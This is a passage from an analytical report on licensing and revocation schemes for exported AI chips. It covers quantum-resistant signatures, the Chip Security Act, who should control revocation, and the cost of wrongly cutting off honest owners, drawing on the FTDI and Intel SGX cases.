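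Larger elliptic curves would give chip designers only a few more years. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST, the US standards agency, will deprecate curves of every approved size after 2030 because a large quantum computer could break them all. Soghoian adds that on 3 December NIST announced it would soon publish a faster timetable. If design of a block began now, it might reach the market between 2028 and 2030, and the chips could be in use for five years after that.

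According to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the NSA's advisory treats the ability to replace cryptography as no less important than its strength. The agency also warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* likewise advises organisations to plan for the ability to change algorithms. Petrie's circuit does not allow this, because he made the key and algorithm permanent to keep owners from tampering with them. If the algorithm failed, shared signing would not help, because an attacker could compute each authority's secret key in turn. Using a separate key for each batch would only make the attacker repeat the work.

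The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA still recommends it after Anthropic's theoretical attack on related mathematics, which is separate from the undisclosed discovery. But at the strength the NSA requires, a signature takes 4,627 bytes instead of 64, so one renewal for a chip with 10,000 blocks would grow from 640 kB to 46 MB. At one transistor per bit, storing the 20,736-bit public key would also use about half of Petrie's 40,000 transistors, leaving the rest for the circuitry that checks signatures. Fewer, larger blocks might make ML-DSA workable.

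The firmware design would cope better. A firmware licence would grow but stay under 5 kB, and the manufacturer could change the algorithm with an update. However, the code that checks the firmware's own signature may be permanent. If it is, an attacker who broke the algorithm used for that signature could install firmware that doesn't check licences.

Petrie's own answer is to mix different kinds of block in the same chip. If some use elliptic curves and others use a quantum-resistant algorithm, an attacker has to break both, because either group can spoil the chip's calculations by not working. The designer cannot replace a broken algorithm after manufacture, but the chip stays locked as long as another remains unbroken.

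Some blocks could use ordinary secret-key encryption, with a different key in each. This is much less vulnerable to quantum computers, but an attacker could extract the keys from the chip, and the issuer would have to store a copy of each key.

Other blocks could use no cryptography. The issuer and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each month the block would request 50 of them at random positions. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the unknown bits in the next licence would then take about a year, at one guess a second. This assumes that the attacker always faces about 25 unknown bits. If the block picked new positions after every wrong guess, some choices would include far fewer unknown bits, and the attacker would need about 1.8 million guesses on average. Petrie adds one-second delays to both making a nonce and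 checking a licence, so the attacker would need about six weeks of guessing for a licence that lasts a month. These blocks would still be a useful addition to a mixed chip, but the secret should be longer or the chip should limit the number of guesses.

### Licensing already in use

Companies already sell chips and software with features that depend on a licence. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. This shows that a manufacturer can ship a chip with some functions locked and unlock them later with a signed file. An Intel processor still works without the extra licence, whereas an AI chip under Petrie's designs would stop working without one.

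A chip could also slow down rather than stop. Ansari compares Intel On Demand with a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an unlicensed AI chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the chip would be almost useless for training a large model, but it could still run diagnostics and request a new licence.

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU, is closer to an expiring licence. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server for a limited period and renews it automatically. If it cannot get a licence, its performance falls. Customers can run the licence server on their own premises, so the system can work without a constant connection to Nvidia.

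The software, rather than the GPU, enforces these licences, and an owner who does not need to share the GPU among virtual machines can run it without a licence. Nvidia's customers also have reasons to pay that smugglers do not, such as technical support and the risk of a lawsuit. The two products show that companies can issue and renew licences on a commercial scale, but neither was built to resist an owner who attacks the hardware.

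## Who would decide: the Chip Security Act and other proposals

Nvidia's attestation guides explain how a verifier should treat a revoked certificate, but not who may ask Nvidia to revoke one. The licensing bodies for disc and display copy protection had to settle that question in their contracts with manufacturers, because revocation can stop products that people have already bought from working properly.

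Under the AACS and HDCP licence agreements, the licensing body carries out revocations. Broadly, it may do so only if the same keys turn up in more than one device, if somebody steals or publishes keys, or if a court or other competent authority orders it to. The manufacturer gets notice and can object, and an arbitrator can settle the dispute. A person who buys a player does not have these rights because they are not a party to the contract. In 2007, AACS's ninety days of notice protected manufacturers but also gave pirates an extra three months.

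These terms would need changes for AI chips. They mostly concern keys, so a stolen GPU whose key is still safe could probably be revoked only by court order. Advance notice is also riskier when the suspect is the chip's owner, who could use the time to move the chip or save licences. The issuer could suspend the chip first and hear the owner's objections soon afterwards.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

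The main proposal in the US Congress is the Chip Security Act, which deals with finding smuggled chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

The bill covers advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It does not cover an H100 that stays in Texas, or the GPUs on the truck from Oakland unless the thieves sent them abroad. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft bill as targeting GPUs for AI data centres and excluding consumer hardware.

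The U.S. Senate's 2025 text of the Chip Security Act required location verification on each covered chip. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Rehman has no legal training, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages, which show what the committee changed.

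The committee's version would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose among options that include audits at the approved site, statements from companies and timed pings. One would be enough, so a chip could comply through audits alone, without cryptographically signing anything.

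The first requirement is also limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This seems to rule out new circuits such as Petrie's security blocks, at least at first. Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms later, on a slower timetable than in the original bill:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a first mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
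| Commerce sets up reporting of diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and stronger ones in December 2030, if at all. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but points out that Commerce may act sooner.

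Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. The Southeast Asian smuggling case supports this criticism, since the accused allegedly had time to prepare for inspectors.

### Reports without revocation

The committee's version would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of destinations of concern. The rule would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It would also require a report when there is evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location.

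This sets a lower threshold than the one supporters described for the 2025 draft. In *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained that companies would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A chip that stops responding because of a broken network link doesn't provide that evidence, but its location is unconfirmed. Under the committee's version, someone would have to report the chip if the fault lasted too long.

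A lower threshold is useful for investigators because a smuggler can stop a chip from communicating. It would work poorly for revocation because many reports would concern honest owners with faulty equipment.

The Chip Security Act does not provide for disabling a chip or revoking its key or certificate. A chip named in a report would keep computing, and its certificate would stay valid unless Nvidia revoked it. The government could investigate and use its existing powers against the people involved.

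Supporters and critics have both overstated the bill's limits on kill switches. The Action Fund claims that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) A manufacturer could still add a kill switch by choice, and Congress could require one in another law. CSIS describes the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, which also goes further than the quoted clause.

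The bill could still help whoever decides on revocations. It would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. If the record included each chip's certificate, investigators could quickly identify the certificates from a missing shipment. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Scott had not previously signalled his support, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses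 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

Negotiators expected to release the final text within days, and it could differ from the committee's version. Two other bills would go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

The Trump administration has been less eager for new controls. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He was talking about limits on sales to China, so his view of checks on chips sold elsewhere is unclear.

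### Supporters and the semiconductor industry

Supporters want the bill because the government has little idea where exported chips end up. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, endorsed the bill, arguing that it would make existing export controls more effective. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

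The Action Fund also argues that location checks could increase legal exports, because the government could approve a sale to Malaysia, for example, and notice if the chips left. It says the government can otherwise reduce smuggling only by restricting sales to whole regions, which would push buyers there towards Chinese suppliers. This argument depends on the checks being hard to fool. Copied keys would do more harm if a regulator had relied on the checks to approve many more exports.

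The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the tracking requirements were feasible and objected that they were new and untested. Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale", that air-gapped data centres could not comply, and that tracking would make American companies less competitive.

The objection about air-gapped sites is weak because the bill would let Commerce accept audits there. The demand for global validation is hard to meet because, as the Action Fund points out, nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying it. But the Action Fund is too confident about ping-based checks, which it describes as accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). That accuracy requires a nearby landmark server and a fast network, and the test in Sofia left a radius of 3,168 km. CSET's proposed testing period would resolve more of this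 disagreement than further letters would.

In November 2026, Representative Foster said Nvidia had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, which weakened the industry's claim that it was not. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's representatives responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. The Action Fund separately quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", so the private remark is at least plausible.

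Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a system would verify a chip's licence before the chip could connect. This is much closer to Petrie's designs than the Chip Security Act is, and it would need an issuer with the power to refuse licences. But if the check took place only when a chip connected to a network, an owner could avoid it by keeping the chip offline.

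### Nvidia and China

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected building kill switches into its chips, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Some people had suggested "find my phone" features as a model for chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia said the comparison "doesn't hold water". Nvidia argued that users control an optional software feature, whereas a hardware backdoor, a hidden way into a system, is there whether they want it or not.

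Nvidia had an immediate commercial reason to be emphatic. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The prospect of American control was enough to make the H20 suspect, even though Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act and the chip had no known kill switch.

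China's position has not softened. After reports in July 2026 that the Senate would add the three bills to the defence bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China has an interest in obtaining the chips, but a hospital in Malaysia that does not object to export controls could share its worry about depending on a foreign government's permission.

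Nvidia's position has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

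Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had expanded its export-control programmes, as Dille reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). Faisal adds that foreign "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) will have to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can keep track of processors to support audits by the US government. The software began a year earlier as an optional tool, but these customers must now use it to do business with Nvidia, so Nvidia can no longer defend it as a feature the user chooses.

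Critics of location checks warned in 2025 that they could lead to more intrusive controls on chips. Foster's plan for operating licences gives that warning some support. However, the power to locate a chip is separate from the power to stop it, which Congress would have to vote for.

### The chipmaker, a government or a court

Nvidia can already revoke a GPU's certificate. It can act within hours, and it knows its products well enough to spot a technical fault that looks like tampering. But it would be judging its own customers. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China. A chipmaker could be lenient with a large customer, or threaten revocation to win a commercial dispute. Petrie's firmware design takes this choice away from the chipmaker by giving the licence-signing key to a regulator, and CSET would likewise have a third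 party run the landmark servers.

A government has better evidence about smuggling, including intelligence and customs records, and can punish people who lie to it. But if the United States alone signed licences, every foreign owner of a licensed chip would depend on its goodwill. A president could threaten to stop renewals during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Foreign owners would then have good reason to buy Chinese chips or try to get round the licence, and each owner who did so would reduce the system's coverage.

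A court could protect owners better. The party that wanted a chip revoked would have to present evidence, and the owner could answer it. But courts are slow, and a judge in California has limited means of establishing what happened in a server room in Johor. Some of the evidence would also be secret. The delay would matter less if the chipmaker could put the chip's certificate on hold during the case. If the hold expired after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it, a hold based on a mistaken accusation would not become permanent through neglect. An owner might still lose money during those 30 days, which raises the question of whether the owner should be compensated.

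To keep a chip with an expiring licence running, a court would have to order the issuer to keep signing new licences. An order not to disable the chip would not help, because the chip stops on its own when the licence expires.

### Five governments and one licence

Several governments could share the decision, as in the arrangements that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe. The number of signatures a licence needs determines who has power over a chip, as a group of five shows:

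| Signatures needed to renew | Smallest group that can renew | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One member | All five |
| 2 | Two members | Four |
| 3 | Three members | Three |
| 4 | Four members | Two |
| 5 | All five | One member |

If renewing a licence requires *k* signatures from *n* members, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is six when there are five members. Requiring more signatures therefore lets fewer members block a renewal.

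Suppose the five members include the United States and Malaysia, and the United States suspects a data centre in Johor of serving a banned Chinese company. Malaysia trusts the operator. If one signature is enough, Malaysia can renew the licences despite American objections. If all five must sign, the United States can shut down the data centre by refusing to sign, and Malaysia could do the same to a data centre in Texas that depended on the group's licences. If three must sign, each side has to persuade two of the other three members.

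The same threshold has a different effect if the members vote on revocation instead of renewal. Suppose two members want the Johor chips to run, two want them stopped, and the fifth is undecided. If renewing a licence takes three signatures, the chips stop. If the chips keep working until three members sign a revocation, they stay on. Because a deadlock leaves the default in place, an owner would want the group to vote on revocation, while a regulator worried about undetected theft would prefer renewal.

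Requiring several signatures protects owners only if each member reviews the evidence independently. If the other four members sign whatever the United States recommends, the United States in effect decides alone. Smaller members might have little choice but to go along, since they would lack their own intelligence about smuggling.

### Several independent issuers

Letting any one of several issuers renew a licence protects owners most. If one issuer goes offline, demands an excessive fee or refuses for political reasons, the owner can apply to another. But this arrangement is the weakest for revocation, because a smuggler can apply to whichever issuer is most permissive. It also makes forgery easier, because a thief needs only one issuer's key. If each of five keys has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the same chance as in the earlier example with three authorities, the chance that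 a thief can forge licences is about 23%. Requiring signatures from any three of the five issuers reduces it to about 0.1%.

The issuers could reduce the first problem by agreeing not to renew any chip on a common revocation list. They would then need a rule for adding chips to the list, such as three votes out of five. The chip would not enforce this agreement, because it would accept any one issuer's signature. Issuers could detect a breach only if they could see the licences the others signed, so the agreement would also need a shared public log. An issuer could still sign a licence and leave it out of the log.

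Membership could change during the chips' lifetime. When several governments jointly produce one signature, each holds a share of a single secret key. They can divide that key again among a new set of members without changing the public key in the chips. However, the old shares would still work, so if three shares were enough to sign, three former members who had kept theirs could go on signing licences together.

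Under the firmware design, the chipmaker's home government could also bypass the group by ordering the company to sign new firmware that accepts licences from that government alone, or that needs no licence. Owners whom the group had refused a licence would willingly install it. To prevent this, the members would have to share control of the firmware-signing key as well, which would give foreign governments a say in every routine update to an American company's products. Petrie's circuit design avoids this problem because its public key is permanent.

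## What it costs to cut off legitimate chips

Some revoked chips will belong to people who have done nothing wrong, whether a chipmaker, a court or a group of governments decides which chips to revoke. In 2014, the chipmaker FTDI cut off many such people, even though its test for counterfeit chips seems to have worked as intended.

### FTDI's driver

FTDI makes the FT232, a small chip that connects older types of equipment to a computer's USB port. Hobbyists' circuit boards, test equipment and some consumer electronics contain it, and it was probably among the most cloned chips in the world, according to the electronics website Hackaday (2014). Some copies carried FTDI's logo and part numbers, so people who bought a gadget usually could not tell whether the chip inside was fake.

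In August 2014 FTDI released a new version of its driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip, and Windows Update delivered it to customers. A programmer who took the driver apart found that it tried to overwrite the chip's product ID, the number a computer uses to recognise a USB device. As Hackaday explained, the code exploited a difference in the silicon to set a counterfeit's ID to zero while leaving a genuine chip unaffected. The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014) reported that Windows, OS X and Linux then all failed to recognise the device, and moving it to another computer did not help.

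Readers complained to Hackaday that the driver gave no warning or explanation, and that the counterfeiters had already been paid. One described a friend whose vinyl cutter stopped working. The friend eventually traced the fault to a fake FTDI chip, could not revive it and had to replace it. Others pointed out that some of the disabled chips were compatible products that did not carry FTDI's name and might have been legal.

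Honest manufacturers also had to act. SparkFun, which sells electronics to hobbyists, immediately began checking its own products, according to its *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips*. Several designers told Hackaday they would stop using even genuine FTDI chips, because no supplier could guarantee that every part was real. Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* argued that a company whose rights have been infringed should go to court instead of breaking people's devices.

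FTDI withdrew the driver from Windows Update in October, within days of the first widespread reports. Its chief executive, Fred Dart, promised a new version that would still reject counterfeits but in "a non-invasive way". The new driver would not work with fake chips, but it would no longer disable them, so their owners could go back to an older driver or use the device with another operating system.

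FTDI's test could show that a chip was fake, but not whether its owner was at fault. Someone who buys a used H100 from a seller who secretly copied its key would be in a similar position to an owner who didn't know their chip was fake. Revoking the H100 would be technically correct, but the buyer would bear the loss while the seller kept the money.

### Intel's slow deadline

In 2022, by contrast, Intel gave honest owners almost seven months to repair a flaw that exposed secrets inside SGX, which left attackers months to exploit it. Researchers disclosed the flaw on 9 August, and Intel planned to stop trusting unrepaired machines by 7 March 2023.

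Intel had a good reason to wait, because many SGX machines at the time could regain trusted status only through a new BIOS, which the manufacturer had to prepare for each product. In *SoK*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined updates from six manufacturers for six earlier flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to release updates for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures leave out products that never received an update and the time owners took to install one.

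If Intel had rejected unrepaired machines after 52 days, about half the products from a typical manufacturer would have failed attestation, and their owners would have had no update to install. Microsoft delivered three of the six repairs through Windows within a week, but repairs loaded that way could not restore a machine's trusted status.

The delay hurt Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines all share one master key. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the researchers' SGX.Fail website, explains that anyone could buy a vulnerable computer, join the network and receive a protected copy of the key. They could then extract the key at any later time, even after Intel stopped trusting the computer. The researchers did this and told the developers on 1 October.

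Three days later the developers blocked all new machines from joining. They estimated that about 4% of the machines already registered were potentially vulnerable. If the new applicants were similar, the freeze turned away about 24 safe machines for every vulnerable one. The developers began readmitting unaffected types of processor on 2 November, so some honest operators waited up to 29 days. Machines already in the network kept running. After the researchers' disclosure, Intel moved its deadline to 29 November for some machines, but popular servers and desktops had to wait until January.

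CyberLink, which makes the disc-playing software PowerDVD, chose not to exclude outdated machines because it could not expect customers to update their BIOS to watch a film. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation keys from an outdated machine and used them to obtain disc keys from CyberLink's server.

*SGX.Fail* concluded that some services needed Intel to distrust flawed machines quickly and others needed time, but a single attestation service applied the same policy to all of them. Intel's current system lets each verifier choose how strict to be. A licence that controls whether a chip can compute is less flexible, because refusing to renew it stops the chip from working whether its user is a hospital or a smuggler.

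### A thousand honest chips for ninety guilty ones

This estimate is original, and its inputs are illustrative assumptions. Suppose an issuer licenses a million AI chips, and the owners of 100 of them have copied the secret keys. A detector catches 90% of these chips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The issuer stops renewing the licence of every flagged chip.

| | Compromised | Honest | Total |
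|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and cut off | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Left running | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Compromised chips are so rare that if a detector wrongly flags just 0.1% of honest chips, 92% of the chips it flags are honest. If 10,000 chips were compromised instead of 100, the same detector would catch 9,000 of them and still flag about 1,000 honest ones.

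Rental prices give a rough cost for a week's outage, since an owner could rent a replacement. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives two early-December prices for the newer B200, $6.62 and $8.92. The table uses the lowest and highest of these four rates.

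| Chips cut off for a week | H100 at $2.74 an hour | B200 at $8.92 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | $460 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 wrongly flagged chips | $460,000 | $1.5 million |
| All million chips in the product line | $460 million | $1.5 billion |

With H100s, the false alarms cost about $5,100 for each compromised chip caught. Revoking the whole product line would also stop the ten compromised chips the detector missed, but would cost about $46 million more for each of them. A regulator might still consider revoking the whole line if a flaw affected every chip in it and no test could identify which owners had exploited the flaw, as with AMD's Milan processors.

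These costs apply only if the chips stop computing, which revoking their certificates would not cause.

The estimate also covers only one round of tests. If the issuer repeated the tests every week and false alarms were independent, about 5% of honest chips, or about 51,000, would trigger at least one false alarm in a year. In practice the same chips might keep failing, perhaps because of a poor network connection, in which case false alarms would affect fewer owners, but repeatedly.

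### Training runs, spare chips and issuer outages

A false alarm during a training run can cost far more than the rent of one chip. The chips in a large run usually exchange results after every step, so if one stops, the others have to wait. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run uses more than 100,000 H100s. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the issuer would cut off about 100 of them. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle costs $274,000 an hour, so in less than two hours the company training the model would lose more than the $460,000 estimated for all the false alarms.

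Operators reduce such losses by saving their progress regularly and keeping spare chips ready. The remaining cost depends heavily on whether the chips are cut off together. If all 100 chips stopped at the same time and restarting took half an hour, the interruption would cost about $137,000. A hundred separate restarts over the week would cost $13.7 million. An issuer could prevent most of this loss by cutting off all the flagged chips in a data centre at once, at an hour agreed with the operator.

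Spare capacity makes an outage cheaper, but the evidence on how much exists is mixed. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, describes a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, suggests that some companies ordered too much. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that GPU rents had risen over the year. Either way, owners could probably find replacements for 1,000 chips.

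Spare capacity could not replace a million chips. Сизов quotes the head of a computing company who estimated that new limits on Chinese customers might free about a gigawatt. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run 500,000 to 700,000 chips. Owners competing for those chips would drive up the price, so $460 million may underestimate the cost of losing a whole product line for a week.

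Permanent revocation also destroys a chip's resale value. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that renting out a B200 recovers its cost in about nine months. At a rental rate of $8.92 an hour, this implies a cost of roughly $58,000 per chip, or $58 million for 1,000 wrongly revoked B200s. Revoking older chips can destroy a lot of value too. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 still rented for about half as much as a B200 four years after its launch.

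The risk of revocation could lower the price even of chips that are never revoked, much as the FTDI affair discouraged designers from using genuine parts. If buyers paid 1% less for a million B200s, owners would lose about $580 million. A public record showing that a chip had passed its checks might reassure buyers, though it would not reveal whether a previous owner had copied the chip's key but not yet used it.

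An issuer could also stop legitimate chips without accusing anyone, by failing to sign licences. Suppose each of the million H100s has a one-week licence, renewal dates are spread evenly, and owners wait until the last moment to renew. If the issuer's servers failed for a day, one chip in seven would stop before the servers recovered. The lost computing would cost $4.7 million, about ten times as much as the week of false alarms. If the failure lasted a week, every chip would stop at some point and the cost would reach $230 million.

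Keeping one unused licence for each chip would prevent both losses, but it would also give every cheat an extra week after the issuer refused to renew.

### Remedies and the time they give a cheat

Most ways of protecting honest owners would also let cheaters keep computing at normal speed for a time. The table shows how much computing each remedy would give them. The periods are illustrative, except for the 52 days, which come from the SGX study.

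| Remedy | Extra computing for a cheat |
|---|---|
| A week's warning before cut-off | 7 days |
| An immediate hold, lifted if the owner is cleared | None |
| A week at half speed | 3.5 days |
| A week at 1% of normal speed | 1.7 hours |
| A 52-day grace period to install a repair | 52 days |
| An inspection within two weeks, before any cut-off | Up to 14 days |
| A 30-day appeal while the chip runs | 30 days |
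| A 30-day appeal while the chip is off | None |
| Replacement in exchange for the old chip | None |
| Compensation after the owner is cleared | None |

Another week of computing may matter little if the cheat has already been training models for a year, but it matters more if the cheat can use that week to move the chip or save up licences. If a developer might send secret model weights to a fake machine, even an hour may be too long. An issuer could therefore tell verifiers to distrust a suspicious chip at once while letting it continue ordinary computing for a week.

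A warning is most useful when the likely cause is a fault the owner can repair, such as a broken network link. The warning should identify the check the chip failed and include instructions for fixing the problem. FTDI's driver gave no such explanation. When the evidence suggests a copied key, a hold like the one in Nvidia's certificate system is safer, and an honest owner loses use of the chip only for the days the investigation takes.

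Slowing the chip down instead of stopping it would help only some owners. A chip that answers questions for customers can still do useful work at half speed, but one in a training run of 100,000 chips would make all the others wait. The operator of that run would do better to remove the chip, so slowing it would be as bad as stopping it. The 1% limit in RAND's scheme would be as bad as a stop for almost every owner.

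Grace periods suit flaws that affect many owners at once, since few of them are likely to be attackers. The length should depend on when repairs become available. Intel's original deadline gave attackers almost seven months, partly for the benefit of the slowest manufacturers. An issuer could instead start a two-week countdown for each product on the day its repair came out. Owners of a product whose repair came out on day 25 would have until day 39, and owners of one whose repair came out on day 125 would have until day 139. Attackers could look for the products with the latest deadlines, so the issuer would still need a final date for everyone.

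Inspections could separate the 90 compromised chips from the 1,000 honest ones, but they are expensive. Renting an H100 for a week costs only $460, probably less than sending an inspector to Johor. For a single chip, it would be cheaper to impose a hold and pay the owner if the alarm proved false. An inspection makes more sense when one data centre has 100 flagged chips.

A second remote test costs less. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would clear all but about one of the 1,000 honest chips and confirm 81 of the 90 compromised ones. But if both tests relied on the same faulty network connection, the second would mostly repeat the first one's errors.

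An appeal lets an owner offer an innocent explanation for the test results. If chips keep running until the decision, every cheat has a reason to appeal, and the 90 caught in the example would gain a total of 2,700 days of computing. Keeping the chips off would deprive the 1,000 honest owners of 30,000 days, worth almost $2 million at the H100 rate. An issuer could keep chips off during appeals only where the evidence is strong, such as when responses under one identity have come from two distant cities at once, and let the others run.

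Replacement helps an honest owner whose chip's secret key has been permanently compromised by a thief. Requiring the old chip in return would expose some cheats. The owner in Johor who left a decoy in the server room and shipped the H100 to Shenzhen would have to bring the H100 back before claiming a new one. The manufacturer would need to physically examine the returned chip, because the decoy has a copy of the H100's key. Replacement is less suitable for someone who unknowingly bought a stolen GPU, because the original owner may want it back.

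Compensation is affordable if it covers only lost rent. In the example with weekly tests, 1,000 false alarms a week at $460 each would cost about $24 million a year. That is $24 for each chip in the system, compared with the roughly $24,000 an H100 earns in a year of continuous rental. The payments would have to change with market prices, since the higher of Сизов's two B200 prices had risen by 40% in three months. They would not cover a stalled training run, which could cost its operator millions, so the issuer and large operators would need to agree in advance on how to handle those losses.

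The issuer could collect the $24 from chip owners as an annual fee, but then it would have little reason to reduce false alarms. If it paid from its own budget, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would save it more than $21 million a year.
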